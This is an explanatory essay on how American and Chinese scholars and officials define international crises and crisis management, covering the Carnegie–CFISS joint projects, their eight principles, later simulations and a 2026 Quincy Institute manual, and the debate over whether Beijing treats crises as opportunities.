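# American and Chinese concepts of crisis and crisis management, and what they imply for a crisis over AI

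## What is an international crisis, and what counts as managing one?

An international crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a threat to major interests, feel short of time and think that fighting has become more likely. Crisis management is the effort to protect one's interests in such a confrontation while keeping it from becoming a war. *Avoiding the Abyss*, a paper from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, counts nine major crises between the United States and China since the People's Republic was founded in 1949. One of them, over Korea, led to war between their armies. The two governments have since agreed to set up a defence telephone link, notify each other of major military activities and follow rules for encounters at sea and in the air. In September 2026 they also agreed to set up a line for incidents involving artificial intelligence. How much these arrangements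 can help depends partly on whether American and Chinese officials mean the same thing by "crisis" and "crisis management".

### American definitions

The most influential academic definition comes from the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld. In their *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (2007), a state is in a foreign policy crisis when its highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. These perceptions must stem from a change in the state's external or internal environment. Brecher and Wilkenfeld began planning a large collection of crisis data in 1975 because, according to the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Project Info*, scholars then had little systematic knowledge of how weak states, or even the Soviet Union, behaved in crises.

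Because the definition depends on what leaders perceive, one government can be in a crisis that the other hardly notices. In *Understanding the Historical Record*, Michael Swaine, a longtime American specialist in US–China crises, treats the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1995–1996 as a full crisis, though many American officials at the time apparently thought it something less. A later example came in October 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the US presidential election. *Avoiding the Abyss* attributes that fear to a misunderstanding.

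American definitions disagree most about the chance of war. Swaine's definition keeps threatened interests and urgency, and adds that a crisis between major powers may endanger the structure of the international system. He uses "near crisis" for a confrontation with high stakes and time pressure but no realistic probability of military conflict. His examples are the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials with information current to August 2026, has a looser third condition, requiring a heightened probability of military conflict *or* of major political and economic damage. By that definition, a confrontation can be a crisis even when there is no realistic chance of war, and *Avoiding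 the Abyss* counts both the Belgrade bombing and the EP-3 collision among its nine crises.

The U.S. Army's *Army Strategic Context and Operational Categories* (2022) defines a crisis as a fast-developing situation that may threaten the United States, its citizens, its forces or its vital interests, and that is important enough for leaders to consider committing military forces. The definition includes no minimum probability of war.

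### Chinese definitions

Chinese specialists took up the subject later and learned much of it from American books. Johnston (2016), in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China*, traces their definitions through two decades of writing. An influential 2003 study by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing research institute, listed three traits of a crisis: a threat to important interests, high uncertainty and a high sense of urgency. It listed uncertainty where Brecher and Wilkenfeld list the likelihood of fighting. A 2006 study from the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, added that crises are sudden and controllable. Another study from the same university, in 2008, added the possibility of escalation to war. By 2015 the university's textbook on strategy had adopted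 Brecher and Wilkenfeld's definition.

Civilian writing defines a crisis in much the same way. Zhang Tuosheng's *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises* (2011) lists a threat to core or major interests, a time limit or sense of urgency, and a serious danger of military conflict. The similarity is not a coincidence, because Zhang had edited a book on US–China crises with Swaine five years earlier. Zhang accepts that financial crises, energy shortages and epidemics may be international security crises, but he does not count them as military ones because they usually cannot set off a military conflict directly.

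The fullest recent military account is the crisis chapter of the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* (2020), a textbook for senior officers. The chapter calls a military crisis a "form of struggle" in international relations. It quotes Brecher and Wilkenfeld, then lists three factors of its own: a threat to a party's major strategic interests, great uncertainty together with little time to decide and communicate, and a fairly large risk that events get out of control and lead to war. The chapter opens by stating that crises have "gradually become the normal state of national security" for China. It gives a defensive reason for studying them, warning that a crisis that escalated into war could destroy what the country has gained from decades of economic reform.

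The textbook also classifies crises by origin and intensity. Some begin by accident, and according to the textbook these seldom run out of control. Others are created deliberately, either by a state that has already decided on war and wants a pretext or by one that pushes towards the brink to force concessions without wanting war. The scale of intensity runs from the sudden incident, or "quasi-crisis", through the tense stand-off to the armed clash, or "quasi-war".

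### Exceptional event or part of a continuum?

The definitions overlap on nearly everything that matters for recognising a crisis, and the differences that specialists report are in emphasis. According to Swaine, many scholars see crises as unusual and short, brought on by an abrupt change in a foreign state's behaviour or some other external event. Some Chinese analysts hold that crises differ from ordinary international politics only in intensity, often begin with domestic causes, and can last a long time. Swaine doubts that these views are widely held in China or that they much affect how crises go.

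David Santoro of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, gives the difference more weight. In Kamphausen's *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (2023), he reads the 2020 textbook as treating military crises as the first stage of a continuum that ends in total war. This reading goes somewhat further than the text. The textbook describes a military crisis as a crossroads between war and peace, which suggests a distinct juncture, and its remark about the "normal state" concerns how often China now faces crises. Other Chinese sources separate crisis from normal life quite sharply. The 2003 study, for example, describes a crisis as a break in a line of normality, after which things rarely return to where they were. The U.S. Army also uses a continuum in its operations manual, *FM 3-0*, which arranges military activity under competition, crisis and armed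 conflict.

The contrast is even weaker on the domestic side. Brecher and Wilkenfeld's definition allows for a change in a state's *internal* environment, and the Chinese textbook reproduces that part of it. Any difference here concerns what leaders suspect during a crisis. The Quincy Institute's manual reports that Chinese leaders tend to expect opponents to exploit domestic upheaval, and may therefore misread signals and overreact.

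Two other contrasts, over fighting and over causes, have firmer support in the texts. The American manual places armed conflict beyond crisis, as something a crisis may escalate into. The PLA textbook treats an armed clash as the highest grade of crisis, so officers trained on it could regard limited combat as part of a crisis and still under crisis managers' control. On causes, Swaine holds that a crisis begins with a disruptive action or event. The textbook accepts that the event may be accidental but argues that chance alone does not produce a crisis. Two states with no basic quarrel will clear up an accident by talking promptly, while the same accident between states with deep grievances is very likely to raise hostility. On this view, analysts should examine the relationship between the states, because the incident may be little more than a symptom of it.

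### Management, prevention and the manager's dilemma

In Swaine's account, crisis management succeeds when the parties avoid the worst outcome, above all war, and still protect or advance their core interests. It does not aim to resolve the dispute that caused the crisis. Zhang describes it in almost the same words and distinguishes it from "military confrontation", in which a government decides to settle the conflict of interest by force even if that means war. He allows for a mixture of the two, in which a government uses limited force but still aims mainly to contain the crisis.

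Both Chinese and American ideas of successful crisis management include the possibility of gain. According to Johnston, Chinese specialists commonly speak of using diplomatic, military and economic means to reach an advantageous position, and from there reducing tension and getting the adversary to compromise. The PLA textbook advocates guiding a crisis in a beneficial direction, though it also calls crisis handling "essentially the art of compromise". The popular claim that *weiji*, the Chinese word for crisis, combines "danger" and "opportunity" is a mistranslation and isn't evidence either way. The American manual says it will give readers a better chance of managing a crisis "or gaining from" it.

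Every government managing a crisis has to show both that it will defend its interests and that it is willing to accommodate the other side, because either signal is risky without the other. The moves that show resolve most convincingly, such as alerts, deployments and public warnings, may provoke the escalation the government wants to avoid. The opponent may also read willingness to accommodate as weakness and press harder. Scholars have proposed rules of prudence to ease this problem, and American and Chinese specialists later jointly accepted eight of them. But Swaine warns that steady accommodation may preserve peace at the expense of core interests, and that the rules may be quite inappropriate for a leadership that wants to "win", meaning to make only the other side back down.

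The dilemma was handled badly in Korea and rather well in Vietnam. In 1950 Beijing massed troops on the Korean border and repeatedly warned that American forces should not advance into the north. The two governments had no diplomatic relations, and American leaders took these signals of resolve for bluff. In the first half of 1965, by Zhang's account, Chinese leaders used several channels to send Washington a message of both resolve and restraint. They said that China did not intend to start a war with the United States and would keep its troops out of southern Vietnam, but that it would answer American actions in kind and that American forces must not cross the 17th parallel, the line between north and south. The United States never launched a ground war against the north, and it barred its military aircraft from entering China on combat missions. The clearer message was probably not the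 only reason, since Washington had also learned in Korea how dangerous it could be to ignore a Chinese warning.

The PLA textbook defines crisis *prevention* as targeted preparation to stop a military crisis from occurring. Its measures include forecasting, contingency plans, drills, hotlines, special envoys and unofficial dialogue. *Avoiding the Abyss* has a similar list, with more on transparency and building trust. In talks between the two militaries, however, Chinese officials usually use "prevention" to mean changing the American policies they blame for crises. This disagreement has delayed official work on crisis management.

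### The main US–China crises since 1949

The table covers the nine crises listed in the Quincy Institute paper, with 1995 and 1996 in one row, and adds the confrontation of August 2022. Which events count as crises is a matter of judgement. The paper mentions serious trouble over Taiwanese referendums in 2007–2008 and a near collision involving the American naval ship *Impeccable* in 2009, but includes neither in its nine.

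| Date and place | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1953, Korea | US forces cross the 38th parallel and approach the Chinese border despite Beijing's warnings | Chinese and US troops fight for nearly three years; armistice in July 1953 |
| 1954–1955, Taiwan Strait | China attacks offshore islands held by Taiwan's government, partly to deter a US–Taiwan defence treaty | Washington makes nuclear threats; Beijing stops after achieving some of its aims |
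| 1958, Taiwan Strait | China shells the island of Kinmen and probes how far the US–Taiwan treaty reaches | More US nuclear threats; Mao drops the plan to take Kinmen and Matsu |
| 1964–1970, Vietnam | The United States escalates the war and bombs the north | Tacit limits hold; Chinese support troops leave by 1970 |
| 1995–1996, Taiwan Strait | Washington lets Taiwan's leader, Lee Teng-hui, visit the United States | Chinese missile tests and exercises; two US carrier groups deploy; no clash |
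| 1999, Belgrade | US forces bomb the Chinese embassy by accident | Washington apologises and pays compensation; Beijing still believes the attack was deliberate |
| 2001, near Hainan | A US EP-3 and a Chinese fighter collide | The two sides settle the questions of crew and aircraft separately |
| October 2020 | Chinese leaders fear a US attack before the presidential election | No attack comes; the scare adds to lasting suspicion |
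| August 2022, Taiwan | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits the island | Chinese live-fire exercises; Beijing suspends several defence dialogues |

### The common summary

Many American specialists believe the two governments want different things from a crisis, even where their definitions overlap. Kamphausen and Jeremy Rausch write in their introduction to the 2023 volume that Washington seeks to restore the previous state of affairs through dialogue and crisis mechanisms, while Beijing may prefer to use the instability to change it. In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, Amanda Hsiao writes that American policy seeks "circuit-breakers", channels and rules that allow a crisis to de-escalate. In Chinese writing she finds a readiness to escalate for advantage as long as it stops short of war, under the motto "fighting without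 breaking" (*dou er bu po*). The Quincy Institute's manual, drawing on simulations and dialogues, reports that Chinese participants tend to look for who is to blame and cite moral principles, while Americans tend to treat the crisis as a problem to solve.

A common summary of these observations is that Beijing responds to a crisis by standing firm on principle and looking for opportunities, while Washington turns to procedures for de-escalation. This is a claim about conduct as well as concepts, and some of the cases above fit it poorly. Washington answered two Taiwan crises in the 1950s with nuclear threats, and in 1965 Beijing spelled out the limits within which both sides could avoid a war.

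## What did the joint US–Chinese projects do, and what did they agree on?

Much of what specialists say about how the United States and China behave in crises comes from a collaboration that began in the 2000s. The American partner was at first the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank where Swaine then worked. The Chinese partner has been the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), a Beijing institute linked to the PLA. Diplomats call such talks between private experts Track 2. Track 1 talks are between officials, and Track 1.5 talks include both. Because Track 2 participants cannot commit their governments, they can speak more freely, but the rules they agree on are not binding.

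### Three confrontations and a joint book

The collaboration followed confrontations over Taiwan in 1995–1996, the Belgrade bombing in 1999 and the EP-3 collision in 2001, all of which damaged relations. In February 2004, American and Chinese participants met in Beijing to discuss how the two countries behave in crises. According to Swaine, the Chinese participants said their government had changed since the days of Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, and that its leaders no longer thought force was an effective way to make limited political gains. One participant added that moral principles still mattered greatly but did not automatically outweigh everything else. The Chinese participants considered the United States far more likely than China to use force in a crisis.

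Swaine thought the claim about Chinese restraint was "probably accurate" as a broad statement. But Beijing was still prepared to use force in response to threats to its core interests or extreme provocation, and an opponent would have to judge when Chinese leaders thought those conditions had been met.

*Managing Sino-American Crises* (Swaine, Zhang and Cohen, 2006) brought together scholars, officials and people who had taken part in the confrontations. Zhang Tuosheng, the Chinese co-editor, was then research director at CFISS. His biography at Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also lists posts at two PLA colleges and one as deputy defence attaché in London. When the Carnegie Endowment (2007) presented the book to policymakers that January, it cited China's recent anti-satellite test as a sign that the risk of conflict remained.

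For each set of cases, the book has an American chapter and a Chinese one. Allen Whiting and Zhang Baijia covered Korea and Vietnam, and Robert Suettinger and Niu Jun covered the three Taiwan Strait crises. Kurt Campbell and Richard Weitz wrote the American chapter on the embassy bombing, and Wu Baiyi wrote the Chinese one. Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific in 2001, and David Bonfili wrote the American chapter on the EP-3 collision, and Zhang Tuosheng wrote the Chinese one. Some of the American authors doubted that their government had done much crisis management. Suettinger put both "management" and "crises" in quotation marks in his title, and Campbell and Weitz asked in theirs whether the bombing offers any evidence of crisis management.

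Together, the American and Chinese accounts show that American reassurances in 1950 did not address China's warning. Whiting explains that American leaders thought China had no reason to worry about their forces in Korea, because Washington had publicly said that it would not attack China. But China's warning was about how far north those forces would go, and some Chinese analysts describe the 38th parallel as the line that kept the two armies a safe distance apart.

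Niu Jun writes that in the 1995–1996 Taiwan Strait crisis, Chinese leaders wanted a "powerful response" that would make Washington take the Taiwan issue seriously. They also meant to contain the crisis by not attacking Taiwan directly and by avoiding a clash with American forces. Washington also limited its response. It sent two carrier groups but kept the second away from Taiwan, apparently because American leaders did not want to severely damage relations. Swaine could not tell whether Beijing had noticed that the second group stayed away.

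The Carnegie Endowment also held a conference in Beijing with another Chinese partner, the China Reform Forum, where American and Chinese analysts discussed military and non-military aspects of the Taiwan dispute. Carnegie's *Preventing and Resolving Conflict Across the Taiwan Strait* (2005) lists the speakers.

### What the comparative studies found

Two chapters of the 2006 book compare the countries directly. Wang Jisi and Xu Hui look for a pattern in past US–China crises from a Chinese perspective, and Xia Liping compares how the two countries manage crises. Xia argues that in a crisis with a small or medium-sized state, American leaders often regard crisis management as a way to win, so they try to extract the largest possible concession while making the smallest one themselves. With a nuclear power, they still want to win but also try to keep the danger tolerable to both sides, so they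 aim for a settlement on American terms without using force. Xia's argument nearly reverses the common summary, in which Beijing seeks advantage and Washington seeks to de-escalate.

This describes the nuclear threats of the 1950s better than the events of 2001, when Washington wrote that it was "very sorry" in order to get its aircrew back. But it does show that each side suspects the other of opportunism.

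While he was a fellow of the United States Institute of Peace, Wu Xinbo, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, drew heavily on the book for a separate study. *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (Wu 2008) compares the three confrontations of 1996, 1999 and 2001. It leaves out the earlier ones because each government then saw the other as a main enemy, and the chance of war was high.

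Wu found that both governments apply pressure during a crisis. After the embassy bombing, Beijing postponed military contacts and suspended talks on human rights. After the EP-3 collision, Washington told its officials to stop meeting Chinese officials socially, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ended nearly all military exchanges. Wu thought these steps made each crisis worse, but that neither government would have had any leverage without them. Domestic opinion also pushed both governments to apply pressure.

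Wu found that the two governments differ mostly in what they attend to first. Chinese officials begin with who is responsible, and they care a great deal about sovereignty, national dignity and symbolic gestures. After the 1999 bombing, they at first wanted a public apology and flags at half-mast on American diplomatic buildings more than compensation or an inquiry into the cause. American officials concentrate on practical objectives, try to reach the other side directly, and enlist allies. Wu thought this made them insensitive. For example, they kept justifying the air campaign against Yugoslavia while Chinese crowds were protesting over the dead.

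Wu's account of 1996 is the most encouraging of the three. Beijing announced the date, place and nature of its exercises in advance and privately told Washington how far they would go. Defense Secretary William Perry at first wanted to send the carriers through the Taiwan Strait, but two senior commanders objected that this would be needlessly provocative. A senior PLA officer told Wu that Washington had assured Beijing the ships would stay out of the strait. So Chinese leaders seem to have known of at least one American limit, however they interpreted the second carrier group's position.

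The EP-3 case went less well, and Wu blamed both governments. Twelve hours passed before a Chinese foreign ministry official met the American ambassador, and Beijing then held the crew longer than necessary. The United States deployed three destroyers and President George W. Bush made a strongly worded public statement, both of which made the dispute harder to settle.

### The eight principles

By 2007, Carnegie and CFISS had also agreed on eight rules for leaders in a crisis, which Johnston lists. Swaine's opening chapter in the 2006 book gives nearly the same eight in slightly different words and explains the reasoning behind them.

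1. Communicate clearly and constantly, and be specific about demands. Direct contact reduces confusion. An opponent who receives several specific demands can accept some and refuse others, which leaves room for a compromise that a few vague demands would not.
2. Pursue limited goals, and be ready to give up unlimited ones. Lower stakes slow the pace of escalation and give diplomacy time to work.
3. Keep military options flexible, respond in proportion, and do not use force lightly. Each side needs time to interpret the other's last move. A sudden leap takes that time away, and so can a military that follows a fixed plan.
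4. Avoid ideological positions, and do not turn a conflict of interest into a moral one. Leaders who publicly declare a matter of principle may feel unable to back down, because their own public would see compromise as weakness or betrayal.
5. Exercise restraint, even when provoked. By leaving a provocation unanswered, leaders slow the escalation and can watch how the opponent's strategy develops.
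6. Issue no ultimatums, and leave the opponent a way to retreat without humiliation. Cornered leaders take bigger risks and may strike first. Stronger powers are especially prone to this mistake, because they overlook how determined a weaker opponent can be.
7. Divide large disputes into smaller ones. Agreement on a small matter builds some of the trust that a larger one requires.
8. Think ahead about unintended consequences. Leaders tend to underestimate the harm that their moves do to the other side's attitude. Hardliners are the worst at this, since they put an opponent's good behaviour down to their own pressure and its bad behaviour down to its character.

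The rules favour some bargaining strategies over others. Swaine, following the American political scientist Alexander George, considers small probes and gradual pressure relatively safe, because a leader can watch the reaction and stop. A *fait accompli*, such as the sudden seizure of an island, works only if the opponent is too frightened or too indifferent to respond, and war may follow quickly if the opponent does respond.

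Swaine doubted that the eight rules would suit a leadership that wants to "win", because most or all of them may weaken its bargaining position. Restraint gives up pressure that the leadership could have applied, and a face-saving exit gives the opponent something to show at home. The rules also conflict with some basic principles of using military power, and may conflict with an officer's standard procedures. Xia attributes the aim of winning to the United States, and many Americans suspect Beijing of the same ambition. A government that believes its opponent is trying to win has less reason to follow the rules itself.

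### How American rules became joint ones

The principles began in American Cold War scholarship. Hu Ping, a senior colonel in the PLA's General Staff Department, did much to bring that scholarship to China. In the early 1990s CFISS sponsored his study of international conflict and crisis management, which listed dos and don'ts taken mostly from American books. Some in the PLA complained that the study was too "Western" and had too little Chinese content, but Chinese specialists continued to cite it.

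In 2003 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations reduced Hu's list to six rules for leaders: seek a peaceful outcome rather than punish the other side, set limited and realistic goals, show restraint, keep communicating, handle issues separately, and avoid treating the crisis as zero-sum. The participants in the Carnegie–CFISS project then worked out the list of eight. Johnston says they drew mainly on Hu's 1993 book, while Swaine credits Johnston with reducing the scholars' rules to eight. Both accounts may well be right, since Hu had worked from the same American literature.

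Chinese specialists' willingness to adopt American principles is evidence of convergence, although the two traditions did not arrive at them independently. Johnston reports that Chinese writers now routinely cite the principles or variants of them, and he finds them in the 2015 edition of the PLA National Defense University's strategy textbook. He concluded from interviews in Beijing in 2011 that the project had helped to spread the principles within China's national security bureaucracies and had made specialists there more critical of their own government's record. Johnston acknowledges that he had been part of the project from the start, so he is partly judging his own work. The citations are firmer evidence than his conclusions from the interviews because anyone can check them.

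Some Chinese writers add that a crisis should stay between the immediate parties, because outsiders bring their own interests and reduce everyone's freedom of action. Others recommend respecting international law, partly because doing so makes crises less volatile and helps a state win support.

Wang Yong of the National Defense University makes a more serious qualification. He holds that China cannot make concessions on national dignity, territorial integrity or national unity. He and a co-author argue that once a crisis threatens core interests, the standard principles no longer apply and China must use resolute methods, including military ones if necessary. Even then, they advise restraint so that China does not threaten the adversary's core interests. On that view, the principles would not apply in a serious crisis over Taiwan, where specialists on both sides most want them to work. Wang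 does not speak for the government, but his argument shows that a Chinese expert can accept all eight principles and still think they do not cover such a crisis.

### Simulations and the 2026 manual

After the book, the partners moved from studying past crises to simulating future ones. Swaine's manual, published by the Quincy Institute in August 2026, draws on more than 15 years of in-person simulations and structured dialogues. Swaine and Johnston led the American side, and CFISS led the Chinese side. The project was unofficial but quite close to both militaries. The Chinese participants were scholars, former officials and retired military officers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency and US Pacific Command funded the American side.

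In the simulations, players responded to an unfolding crisis as their governments might, and the organisers looked for habits that could cause trouble in a real crisis. Players on both sides often showed a healthy fear of uncontrolled escalation and looked for ways to reduce tension while defending their country's interests. The players were not leaders in office, so their choices are limited evidence of how leaders would act.

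Some findings concern distinctions that one side drew and the other could easily miss. Chinese players treated rescuing people differently from recovering equipment. They might let foreign ships search for missing aircrew in waters that China claims, but would not let them retrieve the aircraft. They also regarded a coast guard ship as much less provocative than a warship, while Americans tended to look at what the ship was doing. An American commander who answered a Chinese coast guard vessel with a destroyer might think the response proportionate, but Chinese leaders might see it as a large escalation.

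The Quincy Institute's 2024 paper reports that players on both sides were also likely to assume at first that the other side's uncoordinated statements and actions were parts of one plan. The larger an American deployment was, and the closer in time it came to an ally's move, the more likely Chinese leaders were to conclude that Washington had encouraged the ally.

Early in a simulated crisis, Chinese players sometimes proposed ground rules: neither side should gain at the other's expense, each should give full information and notice before acting, and nobody should change the situation on the ground for the long term. Swaine admits that some Americans may find these proposals self-serving and unrealistic, but he thinks that they, especially the third, could still encourage some restraint. The proposals are hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing goes into a crisis mainly to change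 the status quo, unless the players were saying what they thought Americans wanted to hear.

The manual turns this experience into 13 guidelines. Seven of them restate the original eight principles, with the rules on limited goals and ultimatums now combined. The wording on proportionate response has changed too. Leaders should still match the other side's moves where they can, but they should not do so mechanically, because an automatic exchange of blow for blow can itself block a way out. The remaining six are additions:

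- Leaders should watch for groupthink, which is most likely in a small, close-knit team under pressure of time.
- They should answer attempts at contact promptly, and should not assume that silence from the other side is hostile.
- They should recognise that showing a willingness to escalate can conflict with showing a desire for peace.
- They should consider how historical events, domestic politics and even names may colour the other side's view of a crisis.
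- They should remember that the military advantages of moving fast and attacking first tempt both sides to take large risks. China might strike American forces pre-emptively, for example, or the United States and Taiwan might appear to be preparing to strike the mainland.
- They should not assume that the other side knows where their own limits lie, or that either side has the stronger resolve.

The old list would suit almost any two states in a crisis, while the additions draw more on what went wrong between the United States and China in past crises and simulations. Under the guideline on silence, for instance, Chinese officials would have to reply sooner than they usually do, and American officials would have to be more patient when replies are slow.

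### What the governments have not endorsed

The manual says that participants have already agreed to the guidelines in Track 2 discussions. But it also recommends that the two sides discuss and agree on the proposed guidelines, beginning in Track 2, so it is less clear how much of the new material the existing agreement covers. The agreement on the original eight is still the best documented.

Track 2 participants also developed a procedure for the two sides to follow after a military incident at sea or in the air, in which they would exchange information on the time, place, what happened and any casualties. Participants responded well to the idea of a shared crisis manual with a glossary, so that officials in both capitals would understand how serious a threat particular words conveyed. The 2026 manual only partly fulfils that idea, because Swaine wrote it for American officials.

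The two governments have endorsed much less. Many of the guidelines have come up in the Crisis Communication Working Group, a Track 1 forum where the Office of the US Secretary of Defense meets the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. The two sides have not reached a final agreement on them, according to the manual, which cites private communications from Swaine. The 2024 paper proposed only that officials endorse the rules as voluntary advice to consult before or during a crisis, and officials have not done even that. In 2023 Swaine wrote that both governments had endorsed the need for dialogues on crisis management, but he saw no substantive movement towards an effective capability.

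The main obstacle in official talks has been the dispute over what "prevention" means. Chinese officials suspect that Washington wants rules for crises so that it can continue the patrols and arms sales that Beijing wants to stop, and American officials do not want the talks to become a debate about their policy near China. Private experts disagreed about this too, but they were able to leave the dispute unsettled and discuss crisis management in detail. That is harder for Chinese officials, who might seem to accept the patrols and arms sales if they signed a set of crisis rules.

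## Does Beijing treat a crisis as an opportunity?

Some American specialists think Beijing is also reluctant to accept rules for crises because Chinese leaders expect to gain from crises. Kamphausen and Rausch write that Beijing probably sees a crisis as a chance to advance territorial claims, test American commitments to allies and press other countries to change their policies. If they are right, Chinese leaders would have to give up part of what they want to follow the joint rule on limited goals. People often support this view by citing the Chinese word for crisis, but the serious argument for it is based on what Chinese leaders have done and what Chinese specialists advise.

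### What *weiji* means

The Chinese word for crisis, *weiji*, means a dangerous moment when things start to go wrong. The first character, *wei*, conveys danger. The second, *ji*, here means something like "incipient moment" or "crucial point", when something begins or changes, according to Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, in Pinyin.info's *"Crisis" Does NOT Equal "Danger" Plus "Opportunity"*. Mair rejects the popular reading of *ji* as "opportunity", which supposedly shows that Chinese speakers see both danger and opportunity in every crisis.

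The confusion is understandable, because *ji* also occurs in *jihui*, the ordinary word for opportunity. But *ji* has that meaning only together with *hui* ("occasion"). In other compounds, such as *feiji* ("aeroplane"), it means quite different things.

The word's history doesn't support the popular reading either. According to Mair, *weiji* first appears in the third century AD, meaning "latent danger". It came to mean "crisis" only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when writers matched it with the Western concept, almost certainly by way of Japanese. The double meaning fits the Western word better, because in Greek medicine a *krisis* was the turning point of a disease, after which the patient might get better or worse.

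Specialists read *ji* differently. Johnston reports that some experts take it as the decisive point between life and death, while others prefer "turning point", which leaves room for a good outcome. The 2003 study by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations gives an example of one such outcome, the improvement in relations between Washington and Beijing after the EP-3 collision. *The Etymology of the Character Wei*, a China-studies page from The China Story, even translates the *ji* of *weiji* as "opportunity".

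Even an agreed translation of the Chinese word for crisis would not show how Chinese leaders behave. People rarely think about the parts of a word they use, and an American official who speaks of a crisis is not thinking of the word's origin in Greek medicine. Leaders can also connect crisis with opportunity whatever the word's origin. Xi Jinping told officials in Zhejiang province in April 2020 that "crises and opportunities always exist side by side", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2021). He was talking about the economy during the pandemic, and the Hangzhou government's *Xi's trip to Zhejiang boosts confidence* (2020) connects the same theme with the search for new sources of growth. In a weekly address, Barack Obama likewise praised Americans' ability to find "great opportunity in the midst of great crisis".

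Obama left out the Chinese characters, but other American leaders have been fond of them. *The crisis-(danger)-opportunity trope, de-Sinicized*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, names John F. Kennedy, Condoleezza Rice, Al Gore and John Foster Dulles, who was secretary of state during both Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s. If liking the saying were a sign of opportunism, it would be a sign of opportunism in Washington too.

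### Three different claims

People who say that Beijing treats crises as opportunities may mean that it starts crises to gain something, or that it uses existing crises, whoever caused them. Or they may mean only that it will take risks to avoid ending up worse off after a crisis. Swaine adopts a related distinction from Alexander George. Sometimes one side deliberately starts a crisis to change the status quo. In other cases, a state feels that it has to counter its opponent, or chooses to resist a challenge it could have let pass.

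Mao Zedong started crises partly for gain, but there is much less evidence that his successors have. There is good evidence that Chinese leaders take advantage of crises that have already begun, and that they refuse to come out of them worse off.

Balazs Szanto of Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, writing in Kamphausen's volume, examined ten confrontations in the East and South China Seas between 2000 and 2019. He argues that deterrence is the right response to offensive behaviour but makes defensive behaviour worse. A state acting defensively needs reassurance, combined with signs of resolve. If American officials mistook a Chinese attempt to avoid a loss for an attempt to make a gain, their response could intensify the crisis.

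### Starting a crisis for gain

Many analysts argue that Mao and other early leaders of the People's Republic found crises useful. In Swaine's summary of this argument, a crisis could rally possible friends and allies, show what an adversary intended, and cause trouble between the adversary and its allies. It could also weaken the adversary's resolve and domestic support for its policies.

The shelling of Kinmen in 1954 and 1958 is the best evidence, because Beijing began both operations. Zhang Tuosheng describes Beijing's aims in *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*. In 1954 Chinese leaders wanted to take islands off the coast of Zhejiang, stop raids on the mainland and prevent a defence treaty between Washington and Taiwan. They did not prevent the treaty. In 1958 they wanted to respond to further raids, seize islands off Fujian if they got the chance,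 and find out what the treaty covered.

Mao learned from the shelling that Washington would defend Taiwan itself but did not support using the coastal islands for raids on the mainland, and was even less willing to join a fight over them. He had found a limit to the American commitment and a difference between Washington and its ally. He then gave up the plan to capture Kinmen and Matsu, in order to oppose what he saw as an American attempt to create "two Chinas".

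Even in these cases, China acted partly to avoid a loss, by stopping raids or preventing a hostile treaty. Chinese observers generally describe their country's conduct in territorial crises as preventive deterrence. Johnston finds some evidence that Chinese leaders have been especially sensitive to windows of opportunity closing and windows of vulnerability opening, and he quotes a saying that fighting later is not as good as fighting earlier. A government that reasons this way may start a crisis because it expects to be in a worse position if it waits. Its neighbours have good reason to worry about that, but such a government acts as much from fear as from ambition. Johnston adds that there have been too few cases since Mao to tell how far this thinking has survived.

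China's later record is different. Zhang counts ten military conflicts and wars in which China intervened or became involved during the Cold War, and none between the end of the Cold War and 2011, when he was writing. (In June 2020 a skirmish with Indian troops on the disputed border turned deadly.) Chinese scholars told Swaine and his colleagues that since the economic reforms, and particularly since the Cold War, leaders had come to see crises mainly as disruptions to their plans at home and abroad. Crises offered few if any chances of gain, so leaders thought it better to avoid them or resolve them early.

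Swaine agreed about the 1990s, judging that Beijing had mostly reacted to events and that its demands were limited and generally flexible. The way the crises began supports his view, since the United States let Taiwan's leader visit in 1995 and bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

These judgements call for caution. The Chinese scholars were describing their own government to Americans and may have wanted it to look reasonable. More importantly, the judgements date from before Xi came to power in 2012. Drew Holliday of the US Department of Defense, another contributor to Kamphausen's volume, argues that Xi's government believes it must shape its surroundings, and he expects this to make crises more likely. If he is right, Beijing probably now accepts a higher risk of crises, but it does not follow that it starts them for what it might gain.

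### Using a crisis that has arisen

Chinese writing contains plenty of advice to look for advantage once a crisis has begun. Zhai Kun, a Chinese scholar quoted by Santoro, wants China to "look for opportunities in crises and chaos" as well as deal with them. Johnston connects such advice with *quanbian*, a concept in both traditional and modern Chinese strategic thought. He translates it roughly as weighing the situation and responding to advantageous change, and calls it "absolute flexibility" because the limits on what a leader may do are mainly political, not moral. An expert at the PLA National Defense University applies the idea to crises, saying that one task of leadership is to find and exploit any advantages a crisis may offer. To do this, leaders have to keep looking for ways a benefit on one issue might connect with a benefit on another.

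This flexibility could either calm a crisis or prolong it. Leaders can reach an agreement early if they know in advance which benefits would satisfy them, but if they keep looking for more, they may hold out until the other side gets nothing, which increases the danger of escalation. Johnston finds that some Chinese experts seem to recognise the calming effect but don't give very clear guidance on how to avoid prolonging a crisis. Linking issues also conflicts with the 2003 study's advice to handle them separately.

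An analyst in the PLA's General Staff Department went further and argued that flexible leaders can use small crises to prevent larger ones, and larger crises to prevent war. But a leader could cite this argument to justify provoking a small crisis, so the distinction between using crises and starting them is not always clear.

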